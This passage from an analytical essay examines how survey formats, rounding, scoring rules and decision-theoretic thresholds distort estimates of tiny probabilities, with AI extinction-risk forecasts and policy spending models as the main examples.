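| Superforecasters, percentages | 0.38% | 1% |
| Experts, percentages | 3% | 6% |
| College graduates, percentages | 2% | 5% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

The graduates first put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 50. The new format lowered their estimate by a factor of 600,000, more than any plausible change of opinion about AI could explain.

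The organizers introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered. People may have written large numbers because they associate "1 in X" with lotteries and other long shots. Or they may have compared extinction with the examples and decided it was less likely than a newborn becoming president. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and ask others for "1 in X" without examples.

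The organizers also did not retest the experts or the superforecasters. Both groups should be harder to sway, since many experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on graduates was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the new format lowered the experts' median by a factor of only 600, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

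The lower figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet, and about 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano. Existential catastrophe is a slightly broader category than extinction, but a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes still looks too low. This suggests that the examples may have replaced one distortion with another.

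### Percentage boxes, round numbers and medians

A survey box with a percent sign beside it encourages people to enter a whole number from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to type 0.01, and may enter 0 or 1 instead. If 100 people all believe the chance is 0.1%, and ten of them type 1 while the others type 0, the mean is still 0.1% but the median is 0%. If 60 of them type 1, the mean rises to 0.6% and the median to 1%, which is ten times their actual estimate.

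People with only a vague sense of the chance may also lean toward whatever answer seems normal, as they do when they value gambles. That answer could be well above 1% on a percentage scale, but far below 1% after people see ten examples that include lightning strikes.

A coarser scale can raise answers further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a discussion of the danger at Harvard. The survey used a version of the AI Impacts question but had respondents choose a range of probabilities instead of entering a number. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The researchers who ran the survey suggest that the ranges account for part of this difference. They also mention two years of rapid AI progress, a small change in the wording and, most obviously,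 the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

Round numbers can also make a small change in opinion look large. When most people answer 1, 5, 10 or 50%, the median usually jumps from one of these values to another. On the broad question, AI Impacts found that the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so if two in every hundred respondents had moved from that group to an answer below 10%, the combined median would have fallen too, probably to 5%.

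*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of more than 200 models to the broad AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, in which people often quote 10%, so their answers should not be counted as 200 independent opinions.

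Human researchers are much more divided. When 1,321 of them answered the question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, a spread that the median of 5% doesn't show. In the tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero.

When estimates vary this widely, the choice of average can matter more than any one forecaster's opinion. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 15%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is about 0.9%. A newspaper could accurately report any of these as the group's average.

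### The defence from AI Impacts

Grace replies to many of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that every respondent in 2023 received two questions about extinction or something comparable. One was about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and was the same for everybody. The other was about extinction or similar disempowerment and had three versions, assigned at random. The median was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the fourth, so the result doesn't depend on one peculiar phrase.

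Grace also doubts that people who say 5% really mean something tiny. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1. If 5% were a clumsy way of saying "almost impossible", it would also be unclear what the many people who typed 10% or 50% meant. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. If people gave high answers only because they hadn't thought carefully, we would expect this group's answers to be lower. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the tournament's follow-up is the only time anyone has observed format having such a large effect.

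This makes it unlikely that rounding alone explains the survey's results. But all four questions asked for a percentage, so we can't infer from their agreement how people would have answered in the form "1 in X". The agreement is also a little suspicious, because some of the questions should have different answers. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and another only about cases in which humans are unable to control advanced AI. The second is part of the first and can't be more likely, yet its median was higher, at 10%. People made the same error when they offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for cover against death from any cause. In both studies, different people saw each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

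Other teams have asked similar questions and found lower figures. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in which the median was 2%.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt the common suspicion that worried researchers are more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is reassuring about who took part, but it also means that much of the headline figure comes from people who had barely considered the subject before the survey.

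Grace accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that most individual answers must be far from correct, given how much they differ. She also says that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, since some respondents wrote about other disasters.

### Why low forecasts are hard to test

Weather forecasters can check whether their probabilities are accurate by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Checking small probabilities this way takes an enormous number of cases. The table shows what to expect from 300 independent questions about rare events.

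| True chance of each event | Expected number of events | Chance that none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% |

If a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1% chance and none occurs, those forecasts were probably too high. But the result hardly helps us choose between 0.1% and 0.01%, because at either probability we would likely see no events. By the rule of three, testing forecasts of 0.1% equally well would take about 3,000 events.

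Ordinary scoring rules barely penalize errors in very small probabilities. The Brier score, the usual measure in forecasting tournaments, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 50%, forecasting 60% worsens the expected score by 0.1², or 0.01. If the true chance is 0.1%, forecasting 1% worsens it by only 0.009², or 0.000081. The second forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, but its penalty is more than 100 times smaller, so a person could exaggerate every small chance tenfold and still become a superforecaster.

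Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test. If extinction happens, nobody will be there to score the forecasts or pay the winners. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will do little to show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% was the better estimate, because survival was likely under both.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it happens by 2035, so we could learn within a decade or so whether these forecasts were far too high. But forecasters who are right about a smaller disaster, such as a power grid accident, could still be wrong about human extinction.

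### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By 2025, the organizers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and they scored participants' accuracy on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that later occurred. The first three results are scores on standard tests of language models.

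| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected in 2022, and this affected all four questions. If they were independent, they would together favor the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios of expert to superforecaster probability.

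Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

The organizers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but the correlation between that accuracy and the long-term estimates was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate quarter.

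The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate if it relied on slow progress, since faster progress leaves people less time to prepare. The errors don't show that the estimate is far too low, because extinction requires both that AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and that it then does so. A forecaster who gave the first step a 50% chance, and the second a 1% chance given the first, would put the total risk at 0.5%. If progress convinced her that powerful AI was certain, her total would rise to 1%. To reach the experts' 3%, she would also have to change her mind about how people and AI systems will behave, and she can learn little about that from mathematics scores.

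### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI extinction risk. They describe three ways to arrive at a probability. The first uses past cases, as when a car insurer looks at what happened to similar drivers. The second uses theory, as when an astronomer works out the danger from asteroids using physics and observations of the sky. The third is personal judgment, which is the only option for AI extinction because it has no similar past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate its chance. They regard such a judgment as a feeling expressed as a number.

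Critics of these estimates cite the disagreement in the forecasting tournament as evidence that the judgments measure very little. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk is reliable, because errors about rare events barely affect forecasters' scores.

People disagree even about the basic premises, which is evidence that there is no accepted theory. Many arguments for high estimates assume that AI systems will learn to improve themselves with little human help. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) doubts this. He compares building such systems to creating life from simple chemicals, where scientists have made many of the components but can't make them work together and sustain themselves. Someone who accepts the comparison will give a very low estimate, but no one can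 derive a specific probability from it or from the opposing arguments.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is unfalsifiable in one sense, since ten safe years would be compatible with it. An estimate of one in a million is unfalsifiable in the same sense, so if the objection rules out the high estimate, it also rules out the low one.

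Grace gives two replies to the general criticism. The first is that even rough guesses can correct a false belief. People have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The surveys show that it isn't, whether or not 5% or 10% is accurate. The second is that every policy relies on a guess about the future. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never writes down a probability. She still recommends treating the survey answers as rough estimates and responding with more careful study instead of acting on the exact figures.

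Replacing numbers with words doesn't make the judgments more reliable. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 30%, and neither could tell whether Christiano had become more worried since 2023.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the difference between 0.38% and 3% is too unreliable to be the basis for a precise policy. The graduates' answers give even more reason for caution, since a new format moved them much further than that. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so this doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development because of these numbers, but they recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk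 were negligible. Governments can adopt such measures without settling the dispute about probabilities, as long as the measures are cheap or bring other benefits. Anyone deciding whether to go further has to judge, at least roughly, how large the risk is.

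## What rounding to zero or inflating does to a decision

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discusses a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. He writes that if they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, or one thousandth of the world's population.

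The calculation works only if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.9%. Removing one thousandth of a 3% risk would save about 250,000 lives. If the risk is 0.4%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes a quarter of it, which is a lot to expect from one institute.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is an expected loss of about 33 million lives. Someone who rounds 0.4% to zero ignores that loss, while someone who treats it as 4% acts as though the loss were ten times as large, about 332 million lives.

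Rounding a small risk to zero or inflating it does harm only if it changes a decision. Suppose a government can choose among three programs that cost $1 billion each. The AI program would remove one hundredth of the extinction risk, which saves 332,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 0.4%. A pandemic program would save 1 million lives, and a road safety program would save 100,000.

| Figure the government uses for AI | First choice | Second choice | Lives saved with $1 billion | Lives saved with $2 billion |
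|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (correct) | Pandemics | AI | 1,000,000 | 1,332,000 |
| Zero | Pandemics | Roads | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 4% | AI | Pandemics | 332,000 | 1,332,000 |

Inflating the risk loses 668,000 lives if the budget is $1 billion, and rounding it to zero loses 232,000 lives if the budget is $2 billion. In each case, the other error does no harm. Which error is worse depends on the budget and on what else the money could buy.

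### Fifty small chances

The effect of rounding also depends on how people divide a risk. If AI could cause extinction in fifty independent ways, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance that none of them happens would be 0.999^50, or 95.1%. The total risk would be about 4.9%, an expected loss of about 400 million lives. But someone who considers the fifty dangers one at a time and rounds each to the nearest percent would conclude that there is no risk.

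The total would be lower if the dangers were linked. If all fifty could result only from the same flaw in a widely used system, they might happen together or not at all, in which case the total would be close to 0.1%.

Dividing a risk by time also makes it seem small enough to ignore, as it did for motorists who considered one trip at a time. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covered about 78 years, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, and a government could dismiss that annual figure every year until 2100.

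Long lists can also inflate a risk estimate. A forecaster might write down fifty routes to disaster and give each one 0.1% because she feels silly writing anything smaller. Her total is then 4.9%, even if one in a million would be a better estimate for most of the routes. Comparing the total with a separate estimate of the whole risk would help her notice the problem.

### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

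People often ignore unlikely events to save effort or because the events don't occur to them. Some philosophers go further and claim that a rational person should ignore a small enough probability no matter how much is at stake.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) traces the idea of treating very small chances as zero to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". He was trying to solve a puzzle about what is now called the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance halves each time the prize doubles, so every possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value. Because there is no limit to the number of tosses, the expected value is infinite, but hardly anyone would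 pay even $100 to play.

If we ignore the least likely outcomes, the game is worth a modest amount. The French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk he thought reasonable people disregard. That threshold makes the game worth about $13. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, which makes the game worth about $50.

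Pascal's mugging also motivates the view. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. You think there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. If a happy day is worth $100 to you, his offer has an expected value of $10,000. If that doesn't persuade you, he can promise more days. Someone who maximizes expected value with no limit on how valuable an outcome can be will eventually pay him, but Monton's rule lets you refuse.

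### Problems with a threshold

Any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Small chances also accumulate. At Buffon's own benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day, the risk over a year is about 3.6%, which few people would ignore.

A threshold doesn't prevent extreme gambles either. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10^21.

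A person who follows Buffon's rule and otherwise maximizes expected years will accept the first 9,205 trades. By then she has taken an enormous gamble, giving up a guaranteed year of life for a chance of just over 1 in 10,000 at a far longer life. She will refuse the next trade, although it offers ten times as many years for almost the same probability and looks better than any she accepted.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three problems: it sometimes requires giving up a sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a bigger one, it sometimes requires refusing an increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

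Whether a possibility falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe it. Ten years of happy life could be described as one outcome with a 50% chance, or as millions of slightly different lives that each have a negligible chance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring improbable possibilities can't avoid depending on such descriptions.

One attempted solution, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a person ignores the worst outcomes only if their combined probability is lower. This handles the fifty routes to extinction well, because they are equally bad and their total of 4.9% is far above the threshold. But Cibinel (2023) argues that tail discounting and other precise rules for ignoring small probabilities still lead either to extreme gambles or to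 circular preferences.

A person with a threshold may also pay for something she could have for free. Kosonen illustrates this with lottery tickets and a closely related rule, and the same can happen with Buffon's threshold. Suppose a woman has a ticket that pays $1,000 if five of her numbers come up, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If they do, the organizer will let her swap it for a ticket that pays $100 million if her other two numbers also come up, which then has a 1 in 100 chance. She knows she would accept the swap. Today, though, her chance of winning the $100 million is 1 in 100,000, so she counts it as zero. She would therefore pay up to a dollar now to stop the organizer from making the offer, although she could keep her original ticket just by refusing the swap.

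She can avoid this by deciding in advance to refuse and sticking to that decision. But by then she will think refusing is a mistake.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is always better than a certain, modest one. In its main example, a donor can give $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he doubts our intuitions about such cases because people handle small probabilities badly. For instance, jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million.

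Surveys and insurance experiments support him on that point, but they don't show that the research is the better choice. His main arguments are about the problems with rejecting his view, and they don't assume that people should maximize expected value. He argues that anyone who rejects it must let moral decisions depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about theories that set an upper limit on value. Under such a theory, if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today might count for almost nothing.

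Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines both arguments, and Wilkinson has since defended his own argument against Russell's objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Philosophers have not found a rule for tiny probabilities that avoids every strange result.

### Is the risk from AI tiny?

Critics sometimes compare concern about AI with Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of most published estimates. The writer Richard Hanania notes that in a December 2024 survey of researchers, even the 25th percentile answer was a 1% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment.

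However, the chance of a disaster can be sizeable even if any one action changes it very little. The table compares both the chance and the change with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the share of the risk that an action must remove to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

| Estimate of AI extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk a measure must remove |
|---|---|---|
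| 1 in 30 million (college graduates, "1 in X" format) | About 280 | Impossible |
| Under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) | Under 830,000 | Impossible |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 32 million | 2.6% |
| 3% (experts, 2022) | 250 million | 0.33% |
| More than 10% (Evan Hubinger) | Over 830 million | Less than 0.1% |

LeCun's figure may refer to a different outcome, but if he means extinction, someone with Buffon's threshold could accept his estimate and ignore the danger. They could not ignore the superforecasters' estimate. Someone with Monton's threshold could not dismiss even the graduates' 1 in 30 million, which is tens of millions of times larger than that threshold.

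A single researcher or donor is in a different position. Suppose the risk is 3% and one researcher's career would remove a millionth of it. Her chance of making the difference is 3 in 100 million, well below Buffon's threshold, but her work saves about 250 lives in expectation. If 100,000 such researchers each treat that chance as zero and do something else, together they pass up the chance to remove a tenth of the risk, which would save 25 million lives in expectation.

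Kosonen describes a similar case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. Each of many defense systems has a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would very probably succeed. If every operator ignores his own small chance, the asteroid hits. Pruss (2022) suggests applying a threshold to policies instead of individual decisions, which would also help when one person faces the same small chance repeatedly. In the asteroid case, the operators would have to consider what they can achieve together.

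As a result, an operator with the only defense system would do nothing, while an operator with an identical system would act if enough others had one too, even though each system has the same chance of success. Expected value avoids this oddity because it counts each contribution at its actual size.

A government that sets rules for a whole industry has less reason to worry that its effect will be tiny, but it still needs evidence that a measure works. A 10% chance of disaster doesn't justify a policy that would leave the chance at 10%.

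### When the argument for a low estimate may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

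If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the sum is

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001.

The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the catastrophe is extinction, the expected loss rises from about 8 lives to 83,000.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill.

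Experts can also misjudge the hazard itself. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Correcting a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk. Physicists argued that a particle collider in New York was safe partly because the Earth and Moon had survived similar natural collisions. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone asking the question would live on one that had survived. When they corrected for this, their upper limit on the yearly risk was lower than the original one.

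Critics object that the formula can inflate any risk. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and every argument that it won't could contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

That reply works for pencils, but it doesn't settle what number to use when a mechanism is conceivable but far-fetched. In the example, the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument fails was an assumption. If we use one in a billion instead, the total stays at one in a billion, however likely the argument is to be wrong. The formula makes this assumption explicit but can't justify it, so anyone who wants to raise a low estimate this way needs a reason to think the danger would be substantial if the argument failed.

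The formula can also account for doubt about whether to use it. Ord and colleagues consider a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the correction raises an estimate of one in a billion to one in a million. The remaining 10% chance that the correction is right would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

For AI, the formula makes the most difference to extremely low estimates. If someone has an argument that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and that the risk would then be 1%, her overall estimate should be about 0.1%. The same correction hardly changes an estimate of 3%, lowering it to 2.8%. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies that extinction is 99.9% likely but has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the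 overall estimate is about 91%.

### Jones's model of spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies count as the benefit of saving one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly GDP per person of $85,000.

In the model, society spends a share s of its GDP on safety each year for ten years, and then either goes extinct or survives. The chance of extinction is

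(1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αs).

Here δ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective spending is. In the main case, δ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He assumes society will develop AI in any case, and he gives no value to future generations.

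With these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, it should spend 8.3%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, it should spend nothing. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

Jones doesn't know the true values, so he also runs 10 million simulations with random ones, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

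A simple check suggests that the March 2025 version overstates the case for spending. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The model seems to support more spending because it calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but the cost from only one year of lost consumption.

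The table shows how much this matters. The middle column follows Jones's equation, with his other assumptions unchanged. The last column also counts the cost of all ten years.

| Risk if society spends nothing | Best yearly spending, Jones's equation | Best yearly spending, counting ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None |
| 0.4% | 6% of GDP | None |
| 1% | 16% of GDP | None |
| 4% | 30% of GDP | 6% of GDP |
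| 10% | 40% of GDP | 16% of GDP |

In the last column, rounding 0.4% to zero does no harm, while treating it as 4% leads a country to waste 6% of its GDP every year. In the middle column, both errors are expensive.

The zeros in the last column depend on Jones's assumption that even the first dollars are not very effective. Some measures could achieve much more per dollar. Suppose a $10 billion program would lower a 0.4% risk by 0.001 percentage points. It would save 3,400 lives in expectation among about 340 million Americans, worth $34 billion at $10 million each. Someone who rounded the risk to zero would reject the program.

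Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks, even without considering future generations. Their argument is most convincing for cheap measures. The case for spending a large share of GDP depends much more on the exact probability of catastrophe and on how much the spending would reduce it.

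### The costs of too much caution

If medical advances from AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying AI by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Suppose the delay would also remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If that risk is 0.4%, the delay would save 3.3 million lives in expectation, so it would do more harm than good. Someone who believes the risk is 4% would think the delay saves 33 million lives and support it. Counting future generations could reverse the first result, and so could doubts about how soon AI would cure diseases.

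In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an online extension of that model, adds the options of pausing AI and of growing without it. If an economy can grow well without AI, people have less reason to accept a high risk.

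Excessive caution about one danger also takes money and attention away from other dangers. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, argue that governments can't prepare fully for every threat someone identifies, so they have to set priorities, which requires at least a rough judgment of how probable each threat is. Without that judgment, anybody who can invent a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders.

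Tetlock and colleagues use approximate figures for skilled forecasters to show that catching more real threats means raising more false alarms. To catch 84% of real threats, these forecasters must also raise an alarm for 50% of harmless ones. To catch 99%, they must raise one for 90% of harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible threats are real. The first policy catches about 8 of them and raises 495 false alarms, while the second catches nearly all 10 but raises 891. The figures come from questions about fairly likely events, and the researchers accept that forecasters may do worse with very rare ones.

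After hundreds of false alarms, officials may ignore the next warning even if it is sound. Inflated estimates of AI risk could have the same effect. If campaigners treat a 1% chance of disaster within ten years as a near certainty, and the ten years pass safely, people may conclude that there was never any danger. The safe decade would be good evidence against the campaigners' claim but almost no evidence against the original 1% estimate.

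## Methods for stating and using small probabilities

Researchers have tested several ways to help readers judge whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 is large. Many of their ideas for helping people estimate such a risk without rounding it to zero or inflating it to 1% are still proposals.

### Comparisons with familiar risks

*Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) examined whether people could judge the relative safety of different chemical plants after being told how likely a serious accident was and given comparisons with other risks, such as death in a car accident.

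Sunstein reports that people given only the probabilities offered roughly the same insurance premiums for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart. That context should include comparisons with situations that people already have feelings about, and should show where those situations fall on the probability scale.

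Suppose a plant near someone's home has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing her this year. Each year, roughly 1 in 8,000 Americans dies on the roads and roughly 1 in 17 million from lightning. The plant is much less dangerous to her than traffic but much more dangerous than lightning. If she heard only one of these comparisons, she might dismiss the plant or panic about it.

The choice of examples matters even more when people make the estimate themselves. The graduates who cut their estimate of AI extinction by a factor of 600,000 had just read a list that included several very unlikely events. The chemical plant experiments support using comparisons to help people understand a stated risk more strongly than they support using them to help people estimate an unknown one.

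### Longer periods

If a risk has the same probability p every year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, the chance of no flood during a 30-year mortgage is 0.99^30, or 74%, so the chance of at least one is 26%. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives the expected number of floods, 0.3, which is slightly higher than 26% because some houses flood more than once.

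| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 2.0% |

Stating a risk over a longer period can bring it above a person's neglect threshold. Sunstein cites a study in which people read that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt. When Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave the risks for a lifetime of driving, 39% of people responded more favorably. These answers show what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

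Chaudhry and colleagues tested stating risks over longer periods in six experiments with high stakes. The effect lasted even when people made the decision repeatedly and saw the results, although experience often leads people to disregard a stated probability. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers suggest insurers describe a 1% yearly flood risk as 10% over ten years. For a 0.1% yearly risk, 1% over ten years might still be too low to get people's attention, so insurers might say 18% over 200 years.

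The 30-year figure is useful to someone who expects to own the house that long. The 200-year figure could be useful to a town planning a levee, but no homeowner will face the risk for 200 years. It can also make a bad insurance policy look attractive. If the house could suffer $200,000 of damage and insurance costs $600 a year, the premiums over 200 years come to $120,000, while the expected damage over the same period is $40,000. To avoid misleading people, a leaflet would give the cost and the risk over the same number of years.

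Converting a risk from one period to another also assumes that the yearly risk is constant, which is doubtful for AI. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. When asked about a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. A constant yearly risk that reached 30% in 1,000 years would total about 2.7% by 2100. Part of the gap between that figure and the sceptics' 0.1% comes from the broader question, but the sceptics also seem to expect most of the danger later.

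### Answer formats

Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, says in the same interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Asking for a percentage leaves little room for small answers. On a 10-centimeter line from 0% to 100%, 0.1% is a tenth of a millimeter from zero.

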